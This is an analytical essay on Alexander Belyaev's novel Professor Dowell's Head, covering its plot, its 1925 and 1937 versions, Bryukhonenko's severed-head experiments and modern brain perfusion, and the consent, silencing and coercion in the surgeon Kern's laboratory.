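# Professor Dowell's Head: Belyaev's novel of a captive disembodied mind

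## The book, its versions and its author

*Professor Dowell's Head* is a science fiction novel by the Russian writer Alexander Belyaev (1884–1942), one of the founders of the genre in the Soviet Union. In it, a surgeon in Paris secretly keeps alive the severed head of the man he used to assist, makes it go on doing research, and publishes the results under his own name. Belyaev first told this as a short story in 1925, then reworked it into the full novel, which came out in 1937.

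The novel is relevant to two proposals for outliving one's body. Brain preservation means fixing or cooling a brain to preserve its structure, in the hope of later revival or emulation. Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Someone brought back by either method might have no body, or only the body that other people chose to supply, and would depend on whoever ran the equipment. Belyaev put a character in roughly that position and let him describe it at length. The match is loose because Dowell is living tissue kept alive by a pump, not a copy, but he depends on his keeper in much the same way.

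### The plot

The novel, titled *Главата на професор Доуел* in Bulgarian, opens with the surgeon Professor Kern interviewing Marie Laurent, a young doctor with a sick mother to support. He hires her at forty francs a day on condition that she keep silent about everything she sees. In his laboratory she finds the living head of Professor Dowell, a famous surgeon whose lectures she once attended. Kern says that Dowell died of an incurable illness and left his body to science. He also forbids her to open one particular tap. When she opens it, air flows through Dowell's throat and he can speak. She learns that Dowell still directs the research Kern publishes, and that Kern, once his assistant, may have killed him with an injection during his last asthma attack.

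Kern wants heads he can show in public, so he revives two more. Thomas was a farm boy turned city labourer who died when a lorry ran him over, and Brike was a bar singer killed by a stray bullet. Brike demands a new body. Kern practises on dogs, then joins her head to the body of Angelica Gay, a young woman who died in a train crash. By then Laurent has told Kern that she will denounce him, and he is holding her prisoner.

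Brike runs away, and a friend of Dowell's son recognises her new body as that of Angelica Gay, whom he had loved. Kern has meanwhile had Laurent locked in a sham asylum, and the son and his friend free her. Brike's new body turns gangrenous. Dowell lives long enough to expose Kern, who kills himself to escape arrest.

Mondry (2026), in *The Tékhnē of Surgical Body Transformations and Fedorov's Futurity*, a study of Belyaev's 1920s fiction, attributes the gangrene to Brike's flight, which takes her out of Kern's care before she has healed. Belyaev hints at it earlier, when Kern recommends the plainer of two corpses because the other, Angelica Gay's, has a small wound on the right foot, which he cauterises. Brike insists on Gay's beautiful body, telling him that she is an artiste, not a washerwoman.

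### From the 1925 story to the 1937 novel

The Moscow daily *Rabochaya Gazeta* (The Worker's Gazette) ran the story from 16 June to 6 July 1925. The magazine *Vsemirnyi Sledopyt* (World Explorer) printed it the same summer. SF Encyclopedia's *Beliaev, Alexander* lists the third and fourth issues, but notes some uncertainty about where the serial ran. The publisher ZIF released the story as a book in 1926.

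Some sources give other dates. Gateway to Russia's *Alexander Belyaev* gives 1924. Natasha Manolova, in the preface to the Bulgarian edition, dates the magazine version to 1926 and praises Belyaev for being two years ahead of the first attempts to revive isolated organs, which she places in Leningrad in 1928. The newspaper's run establishes the year as 1925. The exact date matters because Sergei Bryukhonenko exhibited his apparatus for keeping dogs' severed heads alive in September 1925, within three months of the last instalment, and any claim that one man anticipated or copied the other depends on which came first.

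The 1925 story takes place in the United States, and Kern's assistant is a Miss Adams. In the novel, she is Marie Laurent and the laboratory is in Paris. Dowell is still an American. He tells Laurent that he came to France as a surgeon during the First World War, accepted a university chair, and stayed to be near his wife's grave. Belyaev may have added this history to account for the change of setting. It also explains why Dowell's grown son is living with an aunt in England and doesn't know what has happened to his father.

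According to Mondry, Belyaev reworked the original story into a novel in 1928 by adding a second kind of operation, in which a living head is joined to a dead woman's body. An intermediate draft that included this operation was titled "Resurrected from the Dead". Angelica Gay's part in the book, Brike's escape and the lover's recognition all depend on that surgery, so none of them can have been in the original story.

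The operation gives the heads in the novel a possible escape from their condition, which those in the short version don't have. When Dowell asks Laurent to let him die, she can answer that if Kern succeeds with Brike, another surgeon may one day do the same for him. Dowell thinks the chance very slight, but the argument still makes it harder to treat his wish to die as obviously reasonable.

For the published novel, Belyaev also cut an episode in which Dowell's head longs to feel a kiss again. His biographer, Zeev Bar-Sella, found the episode in one of the 1928 versions.

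Scholars do not always distinguish between the versions. Mondry counts *Professor Dowell's Head* among the novels of the 1920s and dates it 1925, but quotes from a 1963 collected edition, which has the long text with Laurent, Brike and the transplanted body. Using the book as evidence of what a Soviet writer imagined in 1925 requires checking that the scene cited existed by then. Looking back in 1939, Belyaev took 1937 as the novel's publication date and regretted the delay, because he thought the book might have been of practical use to experimenters if it had appeared sooner.

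### The plaster bed

Belyaev was born in Smolensk. He trained as a lawyer while studying at a conservatory, and earned a living by painting stage sets and playing in an orchestra. Manolova lists children's home worker, police inspector, photographer and librarian among his later jobs. He became a professional writer only in 1925, at about forty.

As a boy, Belyaev wanted to fly and jumped off a roof to try it. The last of several jumps badly damaged his spine. He seemed to recover, but years later he developed tuberculosis of the spine. Mondry dates the partial paralysis that followed to 1917–1920. SF Encyclopedia extends it to 1921 and gives pleurisy as the first cause, followed by tuberculosis. His mother died of starvation during the civil war. By 1922, according to Gateway to Russia, he could feel his legs again and was learning to walk in a celluloid corset.

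In his 1939 article "About My Works", published in the journal *Detskaya Literatura* (Children's Literature), Belyaev described *Professor Dowell's Head* as largely autobiographical. Illness had kept him in a plaster bed for three and a half years with the lower part of his body paralysed. He could use his hands, but he wrote that his life had shrunk to that of "a head without a body".

The text bears him out, at least where it deals with sensation. Dowell can still smell and feel touch on his face, but the loss of the rest of his body torments him. He feels phantom gout in his missing left foot so vividly that he looks down, and sees the stone floor through the glass plate beneath him. He dreams that he is healthy and says he wakes doubly unhappy. He would trade his whole existence for the weight of an ordinary stone in his hand. He sounds most like a former patient when he admits that he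 barely noticed his body while he had it. He was absorbed in his work and supposed that he lived by thought alone. At home that night, Laurent tries to experience his condition by sitting on her bed and moving only her eyes, brows and mouth. Then she grabs her shoulders and knees, amazed at how much she has.

Belyaev wrote his explanation of the story's origins fourteen years after the story, and authors do tidy up such accounts. I would not be surprised if he gave his illness more importance in hindsight. But the plaster bed was real, and he could not easily have got the details in Dowell's complaints from reading physiology. There is therefore good reason to treat the book's descriptions of sensation as informed testimony, though Belyaev still had his hands, lungs and voice, and Dowell has lost all three.

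The illness explains much less about Kern. Nothing that Mondry quotes from the article suggests that anyone held Belyaev captive or stole his work, and Belyaev named other sources for the medical plot. The first was Charles Brown-Séquard, a nineteenth-century physiologist who had tried to revive the heads of dogs and whose writings, Belyaev said, gave him the idea for a story about revived heads. He also named Bryukhonenko and other Soviet experimenters. Bryukhonenko's results reached the press only in 1926, so they could have shaped the later versions but hardly the first. Belyaev credited the idea for Brike and her kind, whom he called people made of two halves, in part to Soviet surgeons who were moving tissue and organs from corpses into living patients.

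Belyaev was proud of how doctors had received the novel. By his account, professors and students at a Leningrad medical school had discussed its descriptions of joining limbs and nerves, and staff of the Moscow Institute of Blood Transfusion had considered how such operations might help people wounded in battle. He died in the town of Pushkin, near Leningrad, during the German occupation, in December 1941 or January 1942.

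### Did Fedorov influence the book?

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Russian philosopher who taught that humanity's one common task is to use science to overcome death and bring back to life every generation that has died. He meant this literally. His ideas circulated widely in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, and several scholars have seen their influence in Belyaev's revived heads.

The best evidence that Belyaev may have known Fedorov's ideas is that in 1923 he worked in the Soviet postal and telegraph administration, as did Nikolai Setnitskii, a committed follower of Fedorov. Both wrote for the same trade journal. Bar-Sella and the literary scholar Anastasiia Gacheva point to their meeting, and Mondry concludes that Belyaev most likely learned of Fedorov's ideas then. Bar-Sella also cites Belyaev's preface to the first publication, which called the revival of a head "a true resurrection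 from the dead", something once reserved for a deity. The 1928 draft title echoes this language.

The rest of the case for Fedorov's influence rests on resemblance. Gacheva observes that Dowell can think but cannot act, and Fedorov held that knowledge must be proved in action. Mondry discusses a passage where Brike, after receiving Angelica Gay's body, grows modest and loses her taste for cabaret life, a change Belyaev calls a transfiguration. The passage could echo Fedorov, who believed that sexual reproduction and death go together and that a humanity bent on resurrection must become chaste. It could equally come from the popular endocrinology of the 1920s, which held that the glands determine character, and Mondry allows for this too.

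Fedorov, however, wanted people to grow entirely new organs. He considered using parts of one human being to repair another close to cannibalism, and Kern does just that. Kern also talks more like a Fedorovian than anyone else in the novel. When Laurent recoils from the head, Kern asks her whether raising the dead has not been mankind's dream for thousands of years. She replies that she would prefer death to such a resurrection.

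Mondry cites no letter, article or diary in which Belyaev mentions Fedorov, and any author with a Christian upbringing might use the word "resurrection" to describe a dead man opening his eyes. Belyaev had quite likely heard of Fedorov by 1925. He may have built the story on Fedorov's philosophy, but the evidence is only circumstantial, and if he did, the story shows that philosophy in an unfavourable light.

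### Translations and films

Antonina W. Bouis made the first English translation of the novel, which Macmillan published in New York in 1980. Author Wars' catalogue entry *The Head of Professor Dowell* lists another from 2012 by a translator who signs as Maria K., and King Tide Press in Philadelphia published a third, by Carl Engel, in 2021. The anthology *Red Star Tales* (2015) also includes a version, which Author Wars' *Professor Dowell's Head* lists as short fiction, suggesting that it is the early story or an extract. English-language catalogues spell the author's name Belyaev, Beliaev, Belyayev or Beliayev.

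In 1984 Leonid Menaker directed a Soviet film, *Professor Dowell's Testament*, which keeps the novel's premise but changes much of the rest, including the professor's will. In 1989 the Xi'an Film Studio made *The Head in the House*, a thriller by Hu Qingsheng and Liu Yichuan that moves the story to China.

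## How a severed head is kept alive, in the novel and in laboratories

Kern has fixed Dowell's head to a square glass plate on tall metal legs. Tubes run from the cut arteries and veins, through holes in the glass, to a set of tanks. A thicker tube leads from the throat to a large cylinder. Instruments show the temperature and record the pulse. Laurent's daily work is to tend the equipment and the head.

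The plate only holds the head up. The tubes and tanks keep it alive by pumping blood or a substitute through its vessels, which brings oxygen and nutrients to the brain. Physiologists call this perfusion. The thermometers are there because a severed head gets its warmth from the fluid pumped into it. Dowell has no heart, so the pulse instrument can only be measuring the pump.

The throat tube only carries air for Dowell's voice. The fluid supplies his oxygen, so Kern can shut the air tap without physically harming him.

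Belyaev describes the apparatus only in outline. He does not explain how the fluid takes up oxygen or loses carbon dioxide. He gives the head nothing to replace the kidneys, which clear waste, or the liver and glands, which regulate blood sugar and hormones. Nor does he say what stops blood from clotting in the tubes, a problem that real experimenters took decades to solve. He was more interested in how vulnerable the heads are. As Mondry points out, anyone can easily sabotage the machines that keep them alive.

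### Blood for a severed head

People argued about whether a severed head can think long before anyone could perfuse one. The guillotine started the dispute, and an article of March 1799, *On the Probable Sensations of the Head*, summarises both sides. Professor Soemmering held that consciousness lasted for some time after the blade fell, and that the head would even make sounds if it kept its organs of speech and breathing. Professor Wedekind replied that the vessels of the head empty at once, which stops the organ of the mind from working. Kern's machine overcomes Wedekind's objection by refilling the vessels, and it supplies the air that Soemmering's head lacked, though nothing suggests that Belyaev had read either man.

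Physiologists looked for ways to refill the empty blood vessels. In 1812 the Frenchman Julien Legallois, who worked on rabbits, proposed that steadily injecting arterial blood in place of the heart's pumping might maintain life indefinitely. *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (Szentgyorgyi, Butt and Krishnamoorthy, 2025) traces the machines that followed. Carl Eduard Loebell ran blood through pig kidneys in 1849. In the 1860s Alexander Schmidt did the same with dog kidneys in Leipzig, using oxygenated blood from which he had removed the clotting protein. *History of Extracorporeal Circulation* (2003) reports that he also filtered the blood through linen.

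These early researchers had to keep stopping to put oxygen back into the blood. In 1885 Max von Frey and Max Gruber avoided this with a closed circuit. A motor-driven syringe with two valves pushed the blood round in pulses, a heater warmed it, and it picked up oxygen as it spread out in a thin film. Forty years before Belyaev wrote the story, their laboratory in Leipzig had most of what Kern's tanks would need, although it used the machine to study muscle.

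Charles Brown-Séquard, whose writings gave Belyaev the idea, had tried a similar experiment in 1858 with much less equipment. He injected blood into a dog's severed head and saw reflexes return. Historians report that he cut off the head with a sabre, according to *Sergei Brukhonenko* (Ivanyushkin, Reznik and Popova, 2019), a study of the autojektor's inventor. A sabre cut leaves the brain without blood until the experimenter can reach the arteries, and injecting blood by hand cannot replace continuous circulation. Reflexes are also weak evidence of awareness. The brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, controls blinking, swallowing and the narrowing of the pupils, and can keep doing so in patients who show no other sign of a mind. Brown-Séquard had no reason to suppress function in the head, because he was trying to restore it.

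### The autojektor

Sergei Bryukhonenko's work on severed heads began with an observation about typhus patients. As a young doctor in Moscow after the revolution, he noticed that those who also caught cholera seemed to recover from the typhus, and that their blood clotted less readily. His superior, Fyodor Andreev, asked him to explain this by separating the effects of the nerves and of blood chemistry on body temperature. An isolated head would let him do that, because its nerves would be cut off from the body and he could control its blood.

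He recalled that he built the machine and worked out how to isolate a dog's head between 1920 and 1923. One early model stood on a single tripod and included parts from syringes, electric bells and chemical glassware. He made the screws by soldering coins to ordinary nails.

Salon's *Russians who raised the dead*, an extract from a popular book by Frank Swain, describes the version of the heart-lung machine that Sergei Brukhonenko showed to a congress of pathologists in 1925. One electric pump drew spent blood out of a dog's severed head into a glass chamber, where it was warmed and oxygenated, and a second pump returned it. The circuit was not airtight, and eventually the blood clotted and the system failed, but the head lasted about a hundred minutes.

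Bryukhonenko and his colleague Sergei Chechulin credited part of their success to the surgery. Earlier experimenters had used a kind of guillotine, but Bryukhonenko and Chechulin removed the head gradually, in a fixed order of steps. They also let heads die for eight to twenty minutes, then restored signs of life with the pump.

Witnesses at an early demonstration, quoted in Proto Thema's *Video shows Soviet scientists in 1928 attaching a dead dog's head* (2017), recalled that the dog's head reacted briskly to its surroundings, opened its mouth and swallowed a piece of cheese. The narrator of a Soviet film about the work says it also responded to light and sound. *Head Kept "Alive"*, an item that a New Zealand newspaper took from the *Sunday Chronicle* in December 1928, puts the survival time at three hours. It also describes the head as barking with pain and pleasure, but silently, because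 the surgeons had cut its vocal cords. The barking may be a journalist's interpretation of a moving jaw. If the detail is right, the dog could not make a sound, like Dowell when the tap is closed.

The figure of three and a half hours comes from a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in February 1929 described the machine as "a queer-looking affair made of glass and rubber tubing". The report is second-hand and from another continent, so it should carry less weight than the hundred minutes. An improvement of that size is still plausible, because Bryukhonenko had spent the intervening years on the clotting problem and reported on it to a congress in 1928.

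Swallowing and blinking do not show whether the dog's head was conscious, and nobody at the time could reliably record a brain's electrical activity. Bryukhonenko and Chechulin were more careful than their publicists. In their 1928 paper they asked whether they could call what they had seen "life", which they described as "that tempting term", and answered that physiology had no clear definition to apply. Ivanyushkin and colleagues describe no step to keep the head from feeling anything. The demonstrations appealed entirely because the head responded. High officials usually attended them, and they helped Bryukhonenko win an institute with a staff of 150.

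The playwright George Bernard Shaw joked that he was tempted to have his own head cut off so he could keep dictating plays and books without having to dress, eat or be ill. Belyaev had already written about a man in that position, Professor Dowell, who hates it.

Salon also describes one attempt on a human being. In 1934 Bryukhonenko and a surgeon connected the autojektor to the whole body of a man who had hanged himself three hours before. After several hours of pumping, his heart beat, his eyelids opened, and he stared at the doctors as if in a stupor. The doctors were horrified and switched the machine off after two minutes. The story comes from a popular book that emphasizes the macabre, so it needs better support. If it is true, the experimenters' reaction suggests that they had spent years trying to revive the dead without planning what to do with a revived man.

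### Did Belyaev predict it?

Admirers of the novel often claim that he did. The dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1858 | Brown-Séquard obtains reflexes from a dog's severed head |
| 1920–1923 | Bryukhonenko builds the autojektor, by his own account |
| May 1925 | He shows it to the Second Congress of Russian Pathologists, according to Salon |
| 16 June to 6 July 1925 | *Rabochaya Gazeta* runs Belyaev's story |
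| 18 September 1925 | The more usual date for the same demonstration |
| May 1926 | Bryukhonenko and a colleague present new results to physiologists in Leningrad |
| November 1926 | A popular Moscow newspaper covers the work |

Of the two dates given for the first demonstration of the revived dog's head, May falls before Belyaev's story and September after it. The historian Nikolai Krementsov, who has studied this episode closely, places the demonstration some months after the story. September is the safer choice because that date includes an exact day. The May date may come from confusion with the physiologists' congress, which met in May of the following year.

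If the demonstration took place in May, the press ignored it, and Belyaev could have known of it only through someone who was there. If it took place in September, the machine had already existed for about two years. Either way, he did not foresee an invention that nobody had made, and there is no evidence that he copied one. Ivanyushkin and colleagues state that the experiments inspired the novel, which is plausible only for the later versions.

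Both men drew on the same older work. Bryukhonenko and Chechulin's own review covered more than a dozen studies published between 1834 and 1924, including Brown-Séquard's, and another Russian, Aleksei Kuliabko, had revived the severed head of a fish in 1907. Krementsov concludes that neither the writer nor the doctor needed the other, since reviving the dead by scientific means was a widespread idea in a country that had just lost millions of people. Belyaev added a human patient who knows what has happened to him, which no laboratory had produced by 1925 or has produced since.

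### Monkeys, pigs and donated human brains

The pump later saved lives, though mostly through other people's work. In 1926 Bryukhonenko stopped a dog's heart and kept its blood circulating for two hours, using removed lungs to oxygenate it. In May 1953 the American surgeon John Gibbon closed a hole in an eighteen-year-old patient's heart while a machine pumped and oxygenated the patient's blood. Surgeons now use such machines routinely.

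In the early 1950s the Soviet surgeon Vladimir Demikhov grafted the head and forelegs of a puppy onto the neck of an adult dog. In 1970 Robert White, in Cleveland, moved a monkey's entire head to another monkey's body. He joined the blood vessels but not the spinal cord, so the animal could not move or feel its new body. By one account it lived for eight days. White reported clear signs of consciousness in his monkeys, which woke, followed people with their eyes and tried to bite. He wanted them awake and did nothing to keep them unconscious. Vechnaya Molodost (2016), a Russian popular-science site, quotes him as saying that the same operation was fully feasible in humans and would become a clinical reality early in the twenty-first century.

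In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and their colleagues at Yale took a much more cautious approach. They collected pigs' brains from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, connected them to BrainEx, a system that pumped a blood substitute through them for six hours. Circulation and some cell functions returned, but the brains showed none of the organised, brain-wide electrical activity associated with awareness or perception. The team had added drugs to the fluid to stop neurons from firing, and stood ready to anaesthetise and cool any brain that showed such activity.

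The recordings are good evidence that these particular brains were not aware of anything, but because of those precautions, they cannot show whether a brain would have stayed silent without the drugs. Charles Giattino and fellow ethicists, quoted in NPR's *Mind blowing ethical issues as brains of dead pigs are partially revived* (2019), were reminded of a line in the film *The Princess Bride*, in which someone "mostly dead" is still slightly alive. Stephen Latham, a Yale bioethicist and a co-author of the study, pointed out that the work did not count as animal research because the pig was already dead when its brain arrived, and that no existing committee was equipped to weigh the interests of a brain that woke up.

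Members of the Yale team have since founded Bexorg, a company that uses the method to test drugs on donated human brains. Blaze Media's *Disembodied human brains kept 'alive' for drug testing by controversial American startup* (2026), a hostile report that draws heavily on an article in the journal *Science*, puts the number of brains so far at more than 700. Technicians attach four plastic ports to the blood vessels. The machine includes an artificial lung to add oxygen to the blood substitute and an artificial kidney to remove waste, both of which Belyaev's machine lacks. After about 24 hours the staff cut the brain into hundreds of pieces for study. The biologist Pierre-Marie Lledo reports in *Neither alive nor dead* that the company hopes to extend the period to two weeks.

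Researchers use whole human brains because they respond to drugs in ways a mouse's brain may not. The drug company Biohaven has tested compounds on about 130 of them. Its chief science officer told *Science* that one compound had disappointing results in mice but worked in the human brains at a lower dose than expected, which saved a year of development. In a December 2025 paper, Vrselja claimed that the model reproduces the brain's complexity at the level of cells and systems.

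Bexorg prevents consciousness with propofol, a common surgical anaesthetic, and Vrselja states that the higher functions do not return. Descriptions of the brain's remaining electrical activity vary. Lledo writes in one place that the anaesthetic reduces it and in another that the anaesthetic eliminates it. Brendan Parent, a bioethicist who sits on Bexorg's board, calls the brains "almost devoid" of the coordinated firing that even minimal consciousness requires. Nobody has reported any sign of awareness, but the people best placed to detect one work for the company or advise it.

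The anaesthetic also limits the research. It probably alters blood flow, and researchers cannot tell whether a drug causes seizures if the brain is not firing. They will therefore have a legitimate reason to want some of the activity back. If the brain stayed on the machine longer, any lapse in the anaesthesia would also have more time to matter.

### How much of the premise has come true

Machines can now do the work of Kern's pump and tanks. They replace the heart and lungs of living patients and keep the cells of a whole human brain working outside the body for a day. The animal experiments come closer to Dowell's condition. Bryukhonenko's severed dog heads responded to their surroundings for an hour or more, and White's monkeys were plainly awake, though they depended on another animal's heart and lungs.

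Nobody has kept an isolated human head or brain conscious, or given one a voice. Dowell survives for months, far longer than the 24 hours Bexorg manages or the two weeks it hopes to reach. Brike's operation, which lets her walk on another woman's legs, is even further off because a surgeon would have to reconnect a severed spinal cord. The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero has proposed a way to do this but has not done it on a living patient.

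Some of these gaps are technical, but scientists who perfuse human brains deliberately suppress consciousness. No one knows whether a brain on such a machine could wake without that suppression, and finding out would risk putting someone in Dowell's position.

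## Consent, silence and forced work in Kern's laboratory

### The bequest

When Laurent recoils from the head on her first visit, Kern defends himself by citing Dowell's will. As Kern quotes it, Dowell wanted his death to serve science as his life had, and would rather have a fellow scientist dig about in his corpse than a worm. Kern adds that Dowell himself wants the secrecy because he would find it awkward to appear in public so incomplete. Laurent asks how the head expressed this wish and whether it can speak. Kern falters, says that it can answer with its face, and changes the subject.

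Dowell later confirms the will to Laurent, telling her that he left his body for anatomical work but did not expect Kern to revive his head. His son Arthur understood the will the same way, and wonders why Kern would hide the head even from him if Kern had permission.

Someone who leaves his corpse to an anatomist gives away something that he will no longer need and that nobody can hurt. Neither is true of Dowell's head once Kern revives it. Dowell is conscious again, so Kern could ask him what should happen next, and in those early days Dowell would rather be dead. Even a will that requested revival would not settle whether Kern may keep him alive for months after he has said no.

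Dowell never ruled out the revival of his own head, but that isn't the same as agreeing to it. Kern could still have made a better argument than he does. Reviving a human head was the stated goal of Dowell's own research, and the two men had already revived dogs' heads and agreed to say nothing until they could show a human one. Dowell had no doubt that it would work, so he might have guessed what an ambitious assistant would do with his corpse. He had also been planning to revive somebody's head, and Belyaev never explains whose, or how Dowell meant to get that person's agreement. Kern's conduct, however, suggests that he had no permission, since he has witnesses ready to swear that he cremated all of Dowell, head included, after the autopsy.

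If Kern killed Dowell, he can hardly rely on the will, but Dowell cannot tell whether the injected adrenaline or the asthma killed him. When Laurent denounces Kern in public, she says Dowell told her that Kern had poisoned him, which is more than Dowell tells her in any scene.

In the 1984 film, Dowell has invented a reviving solution, and his will asks his assistant, renamed Korn, to use it on him. Korn does so, then puts the body in a car, sets it alight and pushes it off a road to fake an accident. Although Dowell agreed to be revived, Korn still hides him and wants the formula for the solution, which only Dowell knows. Dowell twice gives him a false formula, and when the supply runs out, he dies without revealing the true one. He is in a stronger position than in the novel, where he gave Kern the manuscript of his research before he died and has much less to withhold.

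### The forbidden tap

Kern tells Laurent that opening the tap on the large cylinder will kill the head at once. He promises to explain the system some day but never does. For her first two weeks, she and Dowell communicate by signs. Dowell lowers his eyelids for yes and raises them for no, and sometimes she can read his lips.

He can answer questions with these signs but can hardly raise a subject himself. They are still enough for his work. Each morning Laurent holds up medical journals, and he picks an article by moving his brows. She then runs her finger down the page and pencils a line wherever he signals. She doesn't know why he marks these passages until she sees the same journals on Kern's desk, with the marked passages copied out in Kern's handwriting.

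Kern's lie also leads Laurent to misunderstand the one request that Dowell manages to make. He repeatedly looks at the tap and raises his brows, and she concludes that he wants to die. She refuses out of pity and because she fears being blamed and losing her job. When she tells him that opening the tap would kill him, he signals no three times. She finally opens it, and he thanks her in a voice like a broken gramophone.

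After that they whisper whenever Kern is out. Dowell talks eagerly, as if to make up for the silence, and the lines between his brows smooth out. He says he had guessed Kern was publishing the work as his own, but he doesn't much mind, since money and fame are no use to him and a head claiming copyright would look ridiculous.

Nobody else can check what Kern says about Dowell's wishes, because Kern decides when Dowell speaks and who hears him. Once Kern has other talking heads, he can no longer claim that air would kill Dowell's head, so he tells Laurent instead that Dowell's vocal cords are damaged. When she looks doubtful, he forbids her to let Dowell speak. His servant John has been listening at the door.

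Kern and John close the other heads' taps to silence them when it is convenient. Kern has Thomas silenced for chattering. John closes both heads' taps at night because Brike's nightmares wake him, and she lies there gaping, unable to call anyone. Before Kern shows her to the scientific society, he tells her to keep her answers short. When she begins to ask him for something, he walks out.

Towards the end of the novel, Kern expects a police search and disguises Dowell's head. He shaves it, injects paraffin under the skin of the nose to change its shape, plugs the ears with cotton wool and covers the eyes with opaque black glasses. The first search finds nothing. When Arthur asks whether the police questioned Brike, their chief replies that they didn't question any heads. During the second search, the searchers have almost left the room when Laurent goes back and opens the tap. Dowell, who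 can't see or hear her, asks whether she is Kern.

### How Kern gets him to work

Dowell did refuse once. He was alone in the laboratory when a large beetle flew in, landed on the glass and climbed over his beard, closed lips and eyelid before dropping off his forehead. He had always loathed such insects and could not brush it away. When Kern came in, Dowell told him that he would do no more research.

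Dowell wanted to die, not to get credit, and he had worked out a way to make Kern kill him. Kern would not dare to show the head in public, and he would not keep a useless head that could convict him.

Kern came back late one evening with an electrical apparatus and put electrodes to Dowell's temples. He explained gently that the walls were thick, that Dowell could not scream anyway, and that two men of science ought to be able to agree. He put a cigarette between Dowell's lips, then switched on the current and raised it each time Dowell refused. He then added irritants to the nutrient solution, which caused agonising pain. Dowell still held out, and Kern left in a rage and stayed away for days while Dowell waited for death.

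On the fifth day Kern walked in whistling and continued the experiments without looking at Dowell. Dowell watched for two or three days. Then Kern made several mistakes that could have ruined everything they had done, and Dowell, unable to bear it, signalled to him. Kern let air into Dowell's throat, and Dowell explained the error. Dowell has directed the work ever since. Belyaev doesn't say whether the mistakes were deliberate, but Dowell concludes that Kern outwitted him.

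The torture fails, and Kern gets what he wants through Dowell's attachment to his research, so the work is harder to describe as simply forced. Dowell asks Laurent to put off denouncing Kern until the experiments are finished, because they are all he has left and neither he nor Kern can complete them alone. While planning Brike's operation, Dowell looks fresher and thinks with unusual clarity. Later he has an idea that he believes could transform medicine, and says that he must now live for it, which he calls a kind of noose.

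I think Dowell's work for Kern is still forced. His interest in it is genuine, but when he stopped, Kern tortured him and then ignored him, and neither released nor killed him. Dowell is also not quite the same man who signed the will. When he first understood what Kern had done, he knew he ought to be furious but felt an icy calm, which he attributes to having a motor in place of a heart. If he is right, his physical condition may also partly explain his patience with Kern.

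Dowell can't kill himself, and he says Kern has taken this last human possibility from him. He needs somebody else to shut off his blood supply, and Laurent won't do it. Her reasons are humane and include the hope of a new body for him, but she too is overruling him. When he threatens to stop advising Kern so that Kern will kill him, she begs him not to.

Kern tells Laurent that when the work is complete, Dowell's head will cease to exist and not even ash will remain. Every problem that Dowell solves therefore brings his death closer. Laurent asks Kern to give Dowell a body before the others, and he answers that Dowell's head is too valuable to risk. He tried the operation on dogs before Brike, and he will try it on Brike before Dowell. This caution also protects Kern, because with a body Dowell could walk out and testify.

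### What the others agreed to

Kern treats each of his other subjects differently, and some of them do agree to something.

| Person | Agreed to or asked for | What Kern did | Free to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowell | Anatomical study of his corpse | Revived his head, hid it and made him work | No, and he cannot end his life |
| Thomas | Nothing; he objects on waking, then begs for a body | Revived his head for display and kept putting him off | No |
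| Brike, before she asks for a body | Nothing; she begs Kern to save her or kill her | Revived her head for display | No |
| Brike, after she asks | A new body, though she refuses on the operating table | Sedated her and operated | Kern forbids it; she escapes |
| Angelica Gay | Nothing | Stole her corpse and gave the body to Brike | Nobody can claim her for burial |
| Laurent | A paid job and a promise of silence | Imprisoned her, then had her committed | No, until Arthur helps her escape |

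Thomas is the only one who thinks at once about money. When he learns that the surgeons had to cut away what was left of his body, he says he doesn't agree to it, because nobody hires a man without hands. He asks whether they mean to exhibit him at fairs, and Kern assures him that only scientists will see him.

Brike's case is the hardest to judge, because she does ask for a body. She nags Kern for weeks, treating the matter lightly. When he turns her to face two headless corpses, she says she no longer wants a body. Kern offers the body to Thomas instead, and she panics and chooses Gay's. As Laurent carries her to the table, she screams that she would rather die. Kern orders Laurent to shut the air tap and put a sedative in the blood. Laurent asks whether they can operate against her will, and he replies that this is no time for ethics and that Brike will thank him later.

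Brike does thank Kern, and she flirts with him as she tells him how much she adores her new body. But she had agreed to the operation before she saw what it involved, and changed her mind when she did. That sets her apart from a patient who panics after agreeing, when surgeons do sometimes carry on, and it weakens the argument some would make that her thanks prove Kern was right to ignore her fright. When they next talk, she asks to go home, and he refuses because he means to exhibit her. She tells him that she is neither a little girl nor a slave, and that night she climbs out of the window on a torn sheet.

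When Briquet returns to Kern with an infected foot, he tells her to choose between amputation and death. Delirious and terrified, she refuses the amputation, but he takes the leg off above the knee anyway. A surgeon might defend that decision, but when the infection spreads, Kern cuts off her head again while she is unconscious, to save part of his exhibit. She wakes on the glass plate and whispers that she is without a body again.

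Kern shows the dead even less consideration. Relatives have three days to claim a body from the morgue, so he bribes the staff to let him take one sooner. He first tries to buy the headless body of a girl called Martha from the poor uncle who raised her. The bargaining has reached two hundred francs when the uncle's wife arrives. Kern tells her that he represents a burial charity, and she thanks him and takes the body away on a handcart. He then takes Gay's body without asking anyone, gives her pearls to the attendants and leaves before the crowd arrives. Afterward he follows the newspaper stories about the missing singer with amusement.

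### The asylum

Laurent took the job because her only other offer was in New Guinea during a yellow fever epidemic, and she would not leave her sick mother. Kern raises her pay whenever he suspects her. Once she admits she means to denounce him, he tells her to write to her mother that the patients need her day and night. She refuses, so he drags her to Dowell's head and shuts off its blood supply. Dowell moves his lips to ask whether this is the end. Laurent gives in as his face begins to convulse. Kern turns the blood back on, and Dowell looks at her with something like disappointment. From then on she won't try to escape, because Kern would kill Dowell if she did.

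Later Kern offers to let Laurent visit her mother if she repeats her promise of silence. She answers that he hid the truth when she first promised, and that she would have refused had she known. Dowell could say the same about his will. Kern then argues that Dowell would be rotting in the ground without him, so he has some right to what the head produces. He adds that his methods will bring fathers back to their children, and that where two people wept, only one will weep. Laurent objects that other people suffer for it. He admits this and asks her to think again. When she won't, he drugs her with chloroform, and she wakes up in a private asylum at Sceaux, outside Paris.

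Dr Ravino runs the asylum for people who want a relative out of the way. At most a tenth of his patients are mentally ill, and he has driven some of those mad himself. He keeps a bright lamp on in Laurent's room all night and plays the same mournful tune until she hears it even when it has stopped. He visits every evening to prove to her that she is a liar. This works because he is partly right, as she has lied out of politeness, fear and pity. An old man in the garden talks sensibly to her but claims to be Napoleon when an attendant comes near.

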